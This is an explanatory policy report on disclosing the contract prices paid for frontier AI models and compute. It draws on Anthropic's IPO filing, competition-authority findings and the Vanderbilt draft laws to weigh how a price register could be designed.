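# Public disclosure of the prices paid for frontier AI models and training compute

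## How frontier models and compute are sold

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop the best-known ones. Training a frontier model and running it for customers takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. Developers rent much of this compute from cloud companies, which own data centres full of specialised chips. The three largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nscale, are smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

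Developers and cloud companies publish list prices, which any customer can pay. The biggest buyers mostly pay contract prices, which each negotiates privately with the seller. A price register would reveal these contract prices by keeping an organised record of actual transaction prices that is at least partly open to the public. No general register appears to exist for models or for compute. Anyone deciding whether to create one first needs to know who pays whom and for what.

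### One dollar through the chain

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) describes the industry as a stack in which applications run on models, models run in cloud data centres, and the data centres run on AI chips. Suppose a company that sells a coding assistant spends one dollar on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic is the best example because in October 2026 it became the first stand-alone frontier developer to publish a prospectus for a stock-market listing.

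If the coding company buys through its Amazon or Google account, the cloud company keeps part of the payment. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) put this share at about 16 cents on the dollar in 2025, from roughly $351 million of fees on $2.16 billion of sales. The share may have grown since. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that the three hyperscalers' platforms brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, while fees to "channel partners" rose by $2.7 billion. The three clouds' share would be around 35 cents on the dollar if they received all of that increase, but other firms are channel partners too, so the real figure is probably lower, and an outsider can't tell by how much.

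Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion for the half-year and spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Its total compute bill, which also covers training, research and internal use, was $8.95 billion, or 55 cents per dollar. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that compute cost Anthropic about twice its revenue a year earlier. These figures are averages over the whole company. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving, so nobody outside can work out what it cost to serve the coding company for each dollar it paid.

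Most spending on compute goes to cloud companies, which buy chips from designers such as Nvidia or, like Google and Amazon, design some of their own. The prices they pay for chips are the hardest to find. Even when a developer deals directly with a chip supplier, the public learns the total but not the unit price. For example, Anthropic will pay Broadcom about $161.2 billion in rent for equipment built on Google's chips, but Tom's Hardware found no measure of how much capacity the rent covers.

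| Payment | What outsiders can see | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Application company to model developer | List prices per token | Negotiated rates and minimum spends |
| Model developer to cloud marketplace | Total partner costs, where a developer files accounts | The fee each cloud charges |
| Model developer to cloud company | List prices for rented chips; some contract totals | The hourly price inside a large contract |
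| Cloud company to chip maker | Little beyond company-wide totals | The price per chip |

### Buying access to a model

The basic unit of sale is the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. A customer's software sends text to the model and gets text back, and the developer charges for both, usually at different rates. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, gives the list price of one Claude model in February 2025 as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those rates a request with 10,000 tokens in and 2,000 tokens out costs six cents. List prices are easy to collect. Du gathered them for 318 models on a single day in March 2026 from OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models in one place, and found input prices from one cent to $150 per million tokens. (That range covers very different products, so it is no measure of how much two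 customers pay for the same thing.)

Individual users can instead pay a fixed monthly subscription, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains. A subscription's price per token can be calculated only once the subscriber's usage is known. Subscriptions are the smaller business for Anthropic. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) attributes roughly 80% of the company's first-half revenue to enterprise customers who pay by consumption.

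A third route is through cloud marketplaces. The customer buys Claude on its existing cloud account, and the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic still sets the price and contracts with the customer, so it books the full sale as revenue and the cloud company's fee as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told investors that this treatment inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic responded, according to Reuters, that it follows established accounting practice. The difference between the full sale and what Anthropic receives matters for anyone recording prices, because in 2025 an average of 84 cents of each dollar the customer paid reached the developer. Marketplace sellers can also make private offers, with prices and terms that only the named buyer sees.

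Large customers may negotiate an enterprise contract. Anthropic has been steering them towards multi-year deals that they can't cancel. The customer promises a minimum spend and gets a lower rate per token. These deals are still a modest part of the business. According to Kahn, in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in revenue under contract that it had not yet earned, which is less than it took in during the second quarter alone. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. But many are large enough to bargain. More than 1,900 customers spent at least $1 million each over a year, and about 250 spend $10 million or more.

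### Renting compute

Rented compute is usually priced by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one AI chip for one hour. On-demand customers pay the list price by the hour and can stop at any time. Reserved capacity costs less. In a cloud services inquiry that ended in July 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked providers how they compete on price. According to the CMA's *Appendix B*, one provider described public discounts for customers who pay upfront or commit to a service for a fixed period. These terms are open to anyone, so reserved rates are also list prices.

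Some very large deals are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer owes a minimum whether or not it uses the service. Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion through April 2036. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes a "true-up" clause that requires Anthropic to pay the difference if its actual spending falls short. A developer can also lease equipment and pay rent over several years, as Anthropic does with Broadcom. Anthropic's reported total of minimum purchase commitments excludes equipment leases, so it omits the Broadcom leases, which are larger than any of Anthropic's single cloud contracts.

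Developers sign such contracts partly to secure supply. Demand has exceeded Anthropic's capacity, and the company buys compute well ahead of delivery. When it runs short, it turns to short-term rental, which Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying "typically carries a higher cost per unit". The price of compute therefore depends partly on the length of the contract. As a result, at the end of June 2026 Anthropic owed about $265.6 billion in minimum purchases but held only $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue.

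### Why contract prices differ from list prices

The main instrument is the committed-spend discount. Under the CMA's definition, which Kaur quotes in *CMA inquiry group publishes provisional findings of cloud services market investigation*, the customer commits to spend a minimum across a provider's cloud services over a period of years and receives a percentage off in return. The CMA's *Appendix U* lists the total commitment, the length in years and the discount rate among the terms that matter for such deals at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

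All of these terms are necessary because the discount rate alone can mislead. Suppose a customer commits to spending $100 million in return for a 20% discount. If it spends the full amount on services, it gets $125 million worth at list prices. If it needs only $75 million of discounted services, a true-up clause requires it to pay the remaining $25 million as well. It then pays $100 million for services with a list value of $93.75 million, nearly 7% more than list price. Customer research in the CMA's *The impact of CSAs on competition* found companies using certain cloud services for no business reason other than to reach their spending targets.

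According to the same appendix, Microsoft told the CMA that it does not systematically record eligible spending, the spending that counts towards a commitment, so staff often had to retrieve it by hand. Discount rates and contract lengths were also missing for several contracts. The CMA got incomplete data despite its legal powers to demand information, so designers of a register that relies on routine reporting should expect at least as much trouble.

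Cloud credits, which customers spend on cloud services in place of money, are the other common instrument. Providers give them to new customers, start-ups and researchers, and have made them part of major investments in AI companies. A developer that receives a billion-dollar investment partly in credits has, in effect, exchanged shares for some of its compute, and the bill for that compute won't show the exchange.

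Authorities in the UK, France and the United States have all examined these practices and describe them similarly, but differ on how much harm they do. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that competition in cloud services is not working well, but did not attribute this to the discounts. It found that committed-spend agreements are widespread and influence where customers place their work, but that they do not harm competition in their current form because rivals can compete against them profitably. It did not find that credits currently harm competition either, but was more cautious about them because smaller providers may be unable to match them, and harm could follow if their value grew or their scope changed.

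The French competition authority was more worried in an opinion of June 2023. Ramzanali cites it as saying that credits reach customers just when they are making long-term structural choices, and that small providers are less able to offer them. He also cites it, alongside a US congressional inquiry, as evidence that customers have difficulty comparing effective prices. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked most directly at the AI market. According to Ramzanali, its January 2025 study of the partnerships between hyperscalers and the developers OpenAI and Anthropic found that hyperscalers gave preferential prices to business partners, especially to model companies in which they had invested. Ramzanali argues for breaking up and regulating the cloud companies, and he selects evidence that supports this. Still, the FTC finding bears most directly on a price register, because it means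 that two developers may pay different prices for the same compute depending on who owns their shares.

The UK's relatively relaxed verdict on discounts probably doesn't carry over very far to AI. The CMA was judging cloud services as a whole, and in 2025 it regarded rented AI chips as a side market with a small number of customers, mainly model developers. It had recommended further investigations of Microsoft and AWS under the UK's newer digital-markets powers. According to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026), its board declined on 31 March 2026 to open them for cloud services, so the CMA won't take a fresh look soon.

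### How concentrated the two markets are

Ramzanali puts the hyperscalers' shares of the world cloud market in the last quarter of 2024 at 31% for Amazon, 24% for Microsoft and 11% for Google. The release he cites, from the market analysts Synergy Research Group, is dated 1 February 2024, so the figures probably describe late 2023. Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026) and TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) give newer figures, all based on Synergy's data.

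| Period | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 (probable date) | 31% | 24% | 11% |
| Third quarter 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| First quarter 2026 | 28% | 21% | 14% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% |

The combined share of the three has slipped slightly, to 61%, in a market that grew 55% in a year to $167.7 billion a quarter. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists Oracle and Alibaba next at 4% each, followed by SpaceX (which now owns the developer xAI) at 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic at 2%. These are shares of general cloud revenue, and AI services make up about a third of that revenue. Shares of AI compute alone would look different, because neoclouds had 5% of the whole market in early 2026 but, according to Synergy, a substantially larger share of the AI segments.

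Economists often summarize market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all sellers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal sellers score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives the largest sellers the most weight. Synergy's market share figures for the third quarter of 2026 give the cloud market a score between 1,300 and 1,400. The score is much higher when the market is defined more narrowly. For basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area, the CMA put Microsoft and AWS at 30–40% each in 2024, and those two alone contribute between 1,800 and 3,200 points.

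For model services, Du calculates that the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that there is less need for antitrust action. The decline is believable, but Du's interpretation is too optimistic. Du had no sales volumes and used proxies for market share. Du also calls the market "moderately concentrated" based on a threshold of 2,500, but under the US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. By Du's own figures, the four largest sellers still held 81% of the market. The estimate covers cheap models as well as frontier ones, so buyers of the strongest models probably have even fewer sellers to choose from.

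### Supplier, investor, distributor and rival

In the frontier AI supply chain, unlike most, some companies operate at several stages. Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sells Claude through all three, and competes with their models. All three are also shareholders in Anthropic. The Hindustan Times reports that Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and Amazon about $18 billion, though Mint gives $13 billion for Amazon. Microsoft invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI. Neoclouds have similar ties on a smaller scale. CoreWeave's investors include Nvidia, which sells it chips, and OpenAI, which buys its compute.

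Because of these ties, a compute price may not reflect the full terms of a deal. When Amazon both invests in Anthropic and sells it compute, the two companies can shift value between the share price and the compute price, so a compute contract that looks expensive may come with cheap capital. Ties can also affect supply. Ramzanali, citing the FTC, describes a case in which a hyperscaler moved a start-up further back in the queue for scarce chips to serve a large AI partner.

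They also mean that some companies can see prices that are hidden from others. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", and that this knowledge could influence how much compute they allocate to it and how hard they sell its products. Amazon, Google and Microsoft know what Anthropic pays them for compute, and they can see much of what its customers pay for Claude. A customer bargaining with Anthropic, or a small developer bargaining with Amazon, knows only the list price.

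## Deciding what disclosure is for: proposals and objections

A small developer may want to see contract prices because it suspects that Amazon charges Anthropic less for the same chips. A hospital may want to see them so it can get a better deal on Claude. The developer needs to know what a particular competitor paid, when, and on what terms, while the hospital needs only a recent price range for customers of its size, without names. A register of such ranges would hardly help the developer, and a register detailed enough for the developer would disclose far more than the hospital needs.

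### What each purpose requires

Disclosure can serve four main purposes, and each needs a different design.

| Purpose | Who must see the price | Detail needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing unfair treatment of rival customers | An enforcement agency, or the customer who suspects it pays more | Individual contracts, with dates, volumes, service quality and each customer's ties to the seller |
| Helping buyers bargain | Any prospective buyer | Recent prices by product, volume and contract length, without names |
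| Informing regulators and researchers | Officials and approved researchers, in confidence | Whole contracts, including credits and investments |
| Protecting public money | Everyone | The government's own contracts, with the supplier's name and a price per unit |

Exposing unfair treatment requires the most sensitive information, but that information doesn't necessarily have to be published. The FTC uncovered the hyperscalers' preferential prices without a public register, because it can order companies to hand over documents. But its study covered only three partnerships. A start-up that suspects it is overpaying can't issue such orders, so it must either persuade an agency to investigate or be able to see the prices itself.

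Public spending is the easiest case for disclosure, because the government is a party to the contract and can publish the prices it pays without imposing any duty on private buyers. Ramzanali cites a report that Amazon offered US federal agencies up to $1 billion in cloud discounts, but taxpayers can learn little from that total unless they also know the discounted price per unit.

### Two draft laws

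The most specific proposals are two pieces of sample legislation from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group at Vanderbilt University. One covers model providers and the other covers cloud companies. Both are mainly about unfair treatment.

The model draft in *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) begins with a general rule that a provider may not make any "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers. The rule, modelled on the 1934 law that governs US telephone companies, covers charges, speed, usage limits, uptime and access to new versions. It applies to customers that the provider owns, invests in or partners with, and to customers that have invested in the provider. Amazon, as an Anthropic shareholder, would not be able to get Claude on unreasonably better terms than an unconnected buyer in the same position.

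Providers would be banned from bundling a model with products it doesn't need, favouring affiliates when computing capacity runs short, or charging customers for switching models or using several at once. They also could not use an application company's confidential business information to compete with that company.

The transparency clause would make each provider post three things on its website: its policies on refusing service, its policies on service quality and priority, and "all prices, including charges, rates, fees, discounts, trials" and anything else that substantially affects what a customer pays. Providers could still turn away companies that foreign adversaries control or that appear on sanctions and security lists. Ramzanali and Rajan let Congress choose the enforcement agency.

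The draft has no size threshold, and it defines a foundation model so broadly that almost any AI component that turns inputs into outputs would qualify. Under a literal reading, even a three-person company that sells a spam filter as an online service would have to post its prices.

The cloud draft, which Ramzanali published four months earlier, is stricter. It bans all discrimination in price, access or quality among similarly situated users, whether or not the seller has a good reason. It also bans committed-spend and other volume discounts, cloud credits, free trials and other offers to new customers. Yet its transparency clause still tells cloud companies to post their discounts and trials, although few lawful ones would remain. (A discount for running jobs at quiet hours would probably survive.)

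The cloud draft relies mainly on its bans. If Amazon may not lower its price in return for Anthropic's promise to spend $110 billion, the contract price should be close to the list price, and posting would mainly help catch violations. Starting 12 months after enactment, another section would bar cloud companies from owning or influencing AI model businesses, which would end many related-party deals. Ramzanali argues that each policy works on its own, but a legislator who kept the posting clause and dropped the bans would need a much better posting clause, because private discounts would continue and the public would depend on posted prices to learn about them.

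Enforcement is also stronger in the cloud draft. The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could sue. Any injured customer could also sue, for three times its losses plus legal costs. Suppose a start-up rents a million GPU-hours at $3 each while the seller charges a similarly situated affiliate $2. The start-up has lost $1 million and could recover $3 million. Without disclosure, it would probably never learn about the $2 price.

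### What "all prices" and "similarly situated" could mean

Neither draft makes clear whether a seller must post only its standard rates or every deal it negotiates. Suppose a developer lists a model at $3 per million input tokens but sells it to a bank for $2.10 in return for a promise to spend $50 million over three years. The developer would post only the $3 price and a note telling large customers to contact sales under the narrowest reading, and the bank's contract price and terms under the widest. It could also post the offer without identifying the bank, as a price of $2.10 for anyone who commits $50 million over three years.

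The wording mostly supports the wide reading. The model draft's ban on discrimination uses nearly the same list of prices, fees, discounts and trials, and there the list must refer to what customers actually pay. A rate card would also not address the private discounts that Ramzanali objects to.

Other details also suggest a rate card. The price clause sits between two clauses about posting "policies", and Ramzanali's summary of the cloud draft also refers to disclosing policies on pricing. Neither draft requires sellers to post dates, volumes or contract lengths, and a contract price means little without them. Neither has any rule on confidentiality, which would be a strange omission if the aim were to publish thousands of private contracts.

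Posting offers is probably the most sensible reading. Ramzanali and Rajan say that providers could still sell different tiers of service at different prices "on the open market", and a published offer that anyone can accept fits that description. Railways and telephone companies long published their tariffs similarly. But a seller's lawyers would argue for the rate card, and they might win. A legislator who wants contract prices should write "the price and terms of every agreement in force".

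"Similarly situated" is harder to fix, and neither draft defines it. Sellers can point to differences in volume, contract length, prepayment, credit risk, region and time of use. If all of these count, few large customers are similar to any other. The biggest deals might never have a valid comparison, because only a handful of companies buy compute on Anthropic's scale. If none of them counts, a customer who spends $5,000 is entitled to the bank's price. The model draft bans only unjust or unreasonable differences, which gives an agency some room for judgement, but the cloud draft depends entirely on the undefined phrase.

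Under both drafts, a seller can't justify giving a customer a better price by pointing out that it owns or has invested in that customer. But this doesn't settle how to treat the seller's own products. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, competes with outside coding companies that buy Claude. Because Claude Code isn't a customer, there may be no price to post. To compare it with those companies, a regulator would have to work out what it would pay as an outside buyer, and Anthropic's shared compute pool would make that difficult.

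### The Windsurf case

Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool relied heavily on Claude. By April 2025 Windsurf had annualised revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. On 5 May, news reports said the two had reached a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf it would cut off the company's direct access to certain Claude models within five days. Some frustrated users moved to competing tools.

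Anthropic gave two reasons. A spokesperson said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said at a conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan suspect that competition between Claude Code and Windsurf was a further motive. OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, which makes another coding tool, bought the rest of the company.

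Both of Anthropic's reasons are plausible. It has been short of capacity, and many companies would hesitate to supply a business their main rival was about to own. But the case shows how quickly a model provider can damage a customer that depends on it.

Ramzanali and Rajan's rule is less certain to have prevented the cut-off than they claim. The draft stops a provider from using a customer's ties to it as an excuse for favouritism, but doesn't cover customers with ties to the provider's rivals. Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not similarly situated to other coding companies. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, say more directly that a provider should not be able to cut off a customer because it competes in other areas. Adding a sentence like that to the draft would close the gap.

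A price register would not have revealed the problem, because it records sales and Anthropic had stopped selling to Windsurf. At most, an observer might have noticed later that Windsurf's entries had ended, without learning why. A register might also have missed the treatment of the start-up that a hyperscaler moved back in the queue for chips, because the start-up's price may not have changed. A register meant to expose unfair treatment would need to cover refusals, delivery dates and usage limits as well as prices.

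Harvey, a legal technology start-up, is a better example for price disclosure. OpenAI's start-up fund invested in Harvey, which uses OpenAI's models among others. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that this gives OpenAI a reason to favour Harvey over other legal start-ups, though they offer no evidence that it has done so. Contract prices could help show whether it has. They would matter more if a law banned providers from cutting off customers, since a provider could still drive a customer away by charging it more.

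### Bills introduced in 2026

No US bill introduced in 2026 appears to require AI developers or cloud companies to publish contract prices. The closest bill on cloud pricing is the Vermont Legislature's *H.720* (2026). Its findings list "opaque and complex pricing" among unfair business practices and call for the state's Public Utility Commission to help monitor the market.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* would direct the FTC to write disclosure rules for large model providers. The required information covers training data, testing and the computing power used to train and run a model, but not prices. Outsiders could still use the compute disclosures to estimate a developer's average price if it also disclosed its total spending on compute, but they could not work out the price in any single contract.

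The bill is also a useful model for a price register. Some information would go on the company's own website, some on a central FTC site in machine-readable form, and some only to the FTC. A register could use the same arrangement to give buyers a price range and investigators the full contract.

Other proposals have different aims. Faisal (2026), in *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals*, describes the AUDIT AI Act of November 2026, which would make public companies disclose their AI spending, joint ventures and financing. Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026) covers the return of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would stop the largest technology platforms from favouring their own products. Reason's *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither* (2026) objects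 that this bill would punish companies without proof that they have market power or, in most cases, that they harmed competition. The objection applies even more strongly to the Vanderbilt drafts, which lack that bill's size thresholds. But it is an argument against restricting how companies set prices, not against disclosing those prices.

Ramzanali and Rajan consider three routes other than legislation, but doubt all of them. An FTC rule would almost certainly be challenged in court, antitrust cases would deal with only one developer at a time, and companies have little reason to disclose voluntarily. Europe seems unlikely to act first. According to Ramzanali and Wheeler, the European Commission decided not to extend its Digital Markets Act, which restricts discrimination by large platforms, to generative AI services.

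### Trade secrets and compelled speech

US federal law protects business information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. Negotiated prices can meet that test. Publishing them could hurt buyers as well as sellers. If a coding company's rivals learned what it pays for Claude, they could estimate its costs and see where to undercut it. Anthropic has a similar worry about what the cloud companies know. The Vanderbilt drafts partly reflect this concern, since both forbid sellers to exploit customers' confidential information. Publishing every deal with the customer's name would make some of that information public.

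Disclosure could also cost the government money. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government may owe compensation if it reveals secrets it had promised to keep. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the law made clear that the data could be disclosed. A register limited to new contracts would therefore be easier to defend in court, but it would miss existing deals such as Anthropic's commitment to Amazon, which runs to 2036. The secrecy objection is much weaker against confidential filing or anonymous price ranges than against publishing named contracts.

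A separate constitutional objection concerns free speech. Perault raises it against AI transparency laws in general in *AI Model Facts*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. He explains that the government can usually compel companies to disclose commercial information only if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and disclosing it is not "unduly burdensome". These limits can apply even to confidential filings that only the government sees.

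Perault's own examples suggest that price disclosure would fare better in court than most disclosure requirements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report on their content moderation, reasoning that the law made companies express a view instead of stating the terms of a transaction. A price is a term of a transaction, so a challenge would probably have to rest on the burden of disclosing it.

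### The burden on small firms

Perault worries most that start-ups would bear the worst of that burden. Because the law may punish errors, a company must spend money and staff time checking each disclosure. A large company can have thousands of lawyers and a policy team, while a start-up may not have a general counsel. Different rules in 50 states would multiply the work. If the cost holds back small firms more than large ones, a law meant to help competition could leave the market more concentrated. Larger companies also dislike the patchwork of state rules, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that the industry has asked for a single federal standard.

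The Vanderbilt drafts are open to this objection because they have no size threshold. Ramzanali defends the lack of a threshold for the cloud by arguing that small businesses play no meaningful part in the market and that new entrants should meet the same standards. That argument fits compute poorly because neoclouds are among the few alternatives to the hyperscalers.

A threshold would solve most of the problem. The House bill covers providers whose models have more than 10 million monthly users, took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or meet certain other tests. It also gives small and new businesses templates, advice and three months without penalties. A register could instead set its threshold by contract size. At $10 million a year, it would cover Anthropic's 250 or so largest customers and exempt thousands of smaller ones. Sellers should report the prices, since they issue the bills,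 though even they may find it hard, as Microsoft did in the CMA's inquiry.

### Price differences that help small buyers

US law restricts price discrimination in goods but generally not in services, so companies can usually charge two customers different prices for model access or compute. Economists have long pointed out that this can help poorer buyers. Suppose a developer could sell to 10 large companies that would each pay up to $10 million and to 100 start-ups that would each pay up to $500,000. Charging each group its maximum would earn $150 million and serve everyone. With a single price for all customers, the developer would earn $100 million at the high price or $55 million at the low one, so it would choose the high price and the start-ups would be unable to buy.

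The example is a good reason to be wary of a uniform price, but it isn't typical of this market, where negotiated discounts go mainly to large customers. If disclosure made sellers less willing to discount, those customers would bear most of the loss.

Cloud credits, which the cloud draft would ban, fit the objection better because many go to start-ups. Ramzanali replies that credits help to lock customers in. He may be right, but under a ban, a start-up that would have received $100,000 of free compute would still lose it. The CMA didn't find that credits currently harm competition, which makes a ban harder to justify. Publishing the terms of credits would let small buyers compare offers and still receive them.

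### Prices that go out of date

AI prices can fall fast enough to make a register misleading. If the price of a service halves every six months, a year-old figure is four times the current price. A buyer who relied on it in a negotiation could mistake a bad deal for a good one.

This matters much less for exposing unfair treatment, because an investigator compares what two customers agreed to pay at the same time, and that comparison stays valid however far prices fall afterwards. Old prices also remain relevant when contracts last for years, since a developer may still be paying in 2030 under terms it accepted in 2026.

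Rapid change is also the basis for a broader argument that disclosure is unnecessary. Some investors and other experts believe that the constant threat of a better model stops the leading developer from overcharging. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that the market may instead be a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader can exploit its position for the months after a major release. If so, an annual average price would hide the months when customers overpaid, so a register would need to record each contract's model version and signing date.

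## What companies already publish or file

Parts of a price register already exist, scattered across many documents. Developers post list prices. Companies that sell shares to the US public file accounts and some contracts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Competition agencies can order companies to hand over contracts, and they publish some of what they learn. A few contract prices have become public in these ways, but outsiders usually learn only how much the buyer will pay, not how much compute it will get.

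### List-price pages

A developer's price page shows what a new customer would pay per token today, but not how many customers pay that price or what the others pay. Developers also overwrite old prices when they change them, so a buyer can find last year's price only if someone saved a copy.

The price per token can be a poor guide to the cost of a task, because a newer model may need fewer tokens to do it. Anthropic said in September 2026 that tasks cost about 40% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, and Tom's Hardware quotes the company as crediting "a combination of a lower price and improved efficiency". Suppose a task takes 100,000 tokens at $10 per million, for a total of $1. If the next model is priced at $8 per million and needs 75,000 tokens, the task costs 60 cents, a 40% drop, although the published price fell by only 20%.

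Some sales don't use token prices, so published token rates don't cover them. 22V Research (2026), which writes for investors, notes that AI companies are experimenting with other ways to charge, including success-based pricing, where the fee depends on whether the AI completes the task.

### Anthropic's registration statement

Before a company can list its shares in the United States, it must file a registration statement, which contains the prospectus for investors. It can first submit drafts to the SEC confidentially, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Reuters obtained a draft and reported its contents in late September. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, amended the filing on 2 and 10 November, and began trading on 19 November.

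The amounts changed between the draft and the October filing, so anyone who quotes them needs to know which version they come from. The Reuters story *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, carried by CNA, gives the draft figures, and Tom's Hardware gives those in the October filing.

| Supplier | September draft | October filing | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
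| Google | At least $111.1 billion | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $31.4 billion | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
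| SpaceX, through its subsidiary SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Up to $84.5 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Only the Amazon figure stayed the same. The Microsoft and SpaceX figures each grew by about 43%. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), the amendment of 10 November did not change the SpaceX terms.

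The SpaceX figure is also a maximum: SpaceX could receive up to $120.5 billion, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft are owed at least the amounts given for them. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity has been delivered, probably in December 2026. Infobae calculates that if either side gave notice as early as possible, the contracts would end around late April and late June 2027. Even if Anthropic paid the full monthly fee from December to the end of June, it would pay about $22 billion for those months, less than a fifth of the maximum.

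Published totals obscure this difference. The $518 billion in the September headline adds up six suppliers' figures and counts SpaceX's cancellable ceiling in full, as though it were as binding as Amazon's minimum. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a Fortune report on the October filing, gives a range of $542 billion to $567 billion. Tom's Hardware added up the deals named in the same filing and got $782 billion to $807 billion. Anthropic had left its own total blank but filled it in a week later. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the figure covers spending through 2045. By 10 November, the total was $900.9 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. A register that published only totals would probably cause the same confusion.

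### Why $110 billion gives no unit price

The Amazon contract is the simplest to work through because it runs for exactly ten years. Its $110 billion minimum averages $11 billion a year, though actual payments will probably start lower and rise as Amazon delivers more capacity.

An outsider would need to know what Anthropic gets for that money to work out a price. If Amazon charged $2 for each chip-hour, $11 billion would buy 5.5 billion chip-hours, enough to run about 630,000 chips all year. At $4, it would be enough for about 315,000. Both prices are consistent with everything Anthropic has disclosed about the contract. Anthropic also doesn't split its Amazon spending by type of chip, and an hour on one of Amazon's own Trainium chips is a different product from an hour on an Nvidia chip.

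One published figure includes both the money committed and the capacity it covers. Reuters reported from the draft that by early 2026 Anthropic had long-term commitments of more than $417 billion for 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity, or about $119 billion per gigawatt. But the agreements last anywhere from one to 20 years, and a gigawatt for one year is worth much less than a gigawatt for 20. A gigawatt also measures electrical power, and newer chips do more computing with the same power. The figure is useful for checking whether another estimate is wildly wrong, but it is too rough for a buyer to use in negotiating a price.

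The filing gives much more detail about how suppliers finance Anthropic. Mint reports that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, each tied to a target for computing capacity. Broadcom may lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover its lease payments. UA.News reports an interest rate of 9%, rising to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions. Outsiders cannot find out how many chips the lease payments cover.

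Investors read a prospectus to judge whether Anthropic can pay its bills, and for that the size, timing and firmness of each commitment matter more than the hourly rate.

### Why the price of training stays hidden

Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, of which $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use of Claude accounted for at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

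This remainder includes abandoned experiments, tests of finished models and employees' everyday use of Claude, as well as the training runs that produced new models, so it isn't the price of training. An outsider can't separate these uses because Anthropic pools its compute.

The division also depends on accounting choices. Anthropic had about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. If it had classed another $1 billion of research compute as serving, it would have had 79 cents left, though it would have paid its suppliers the same amount.

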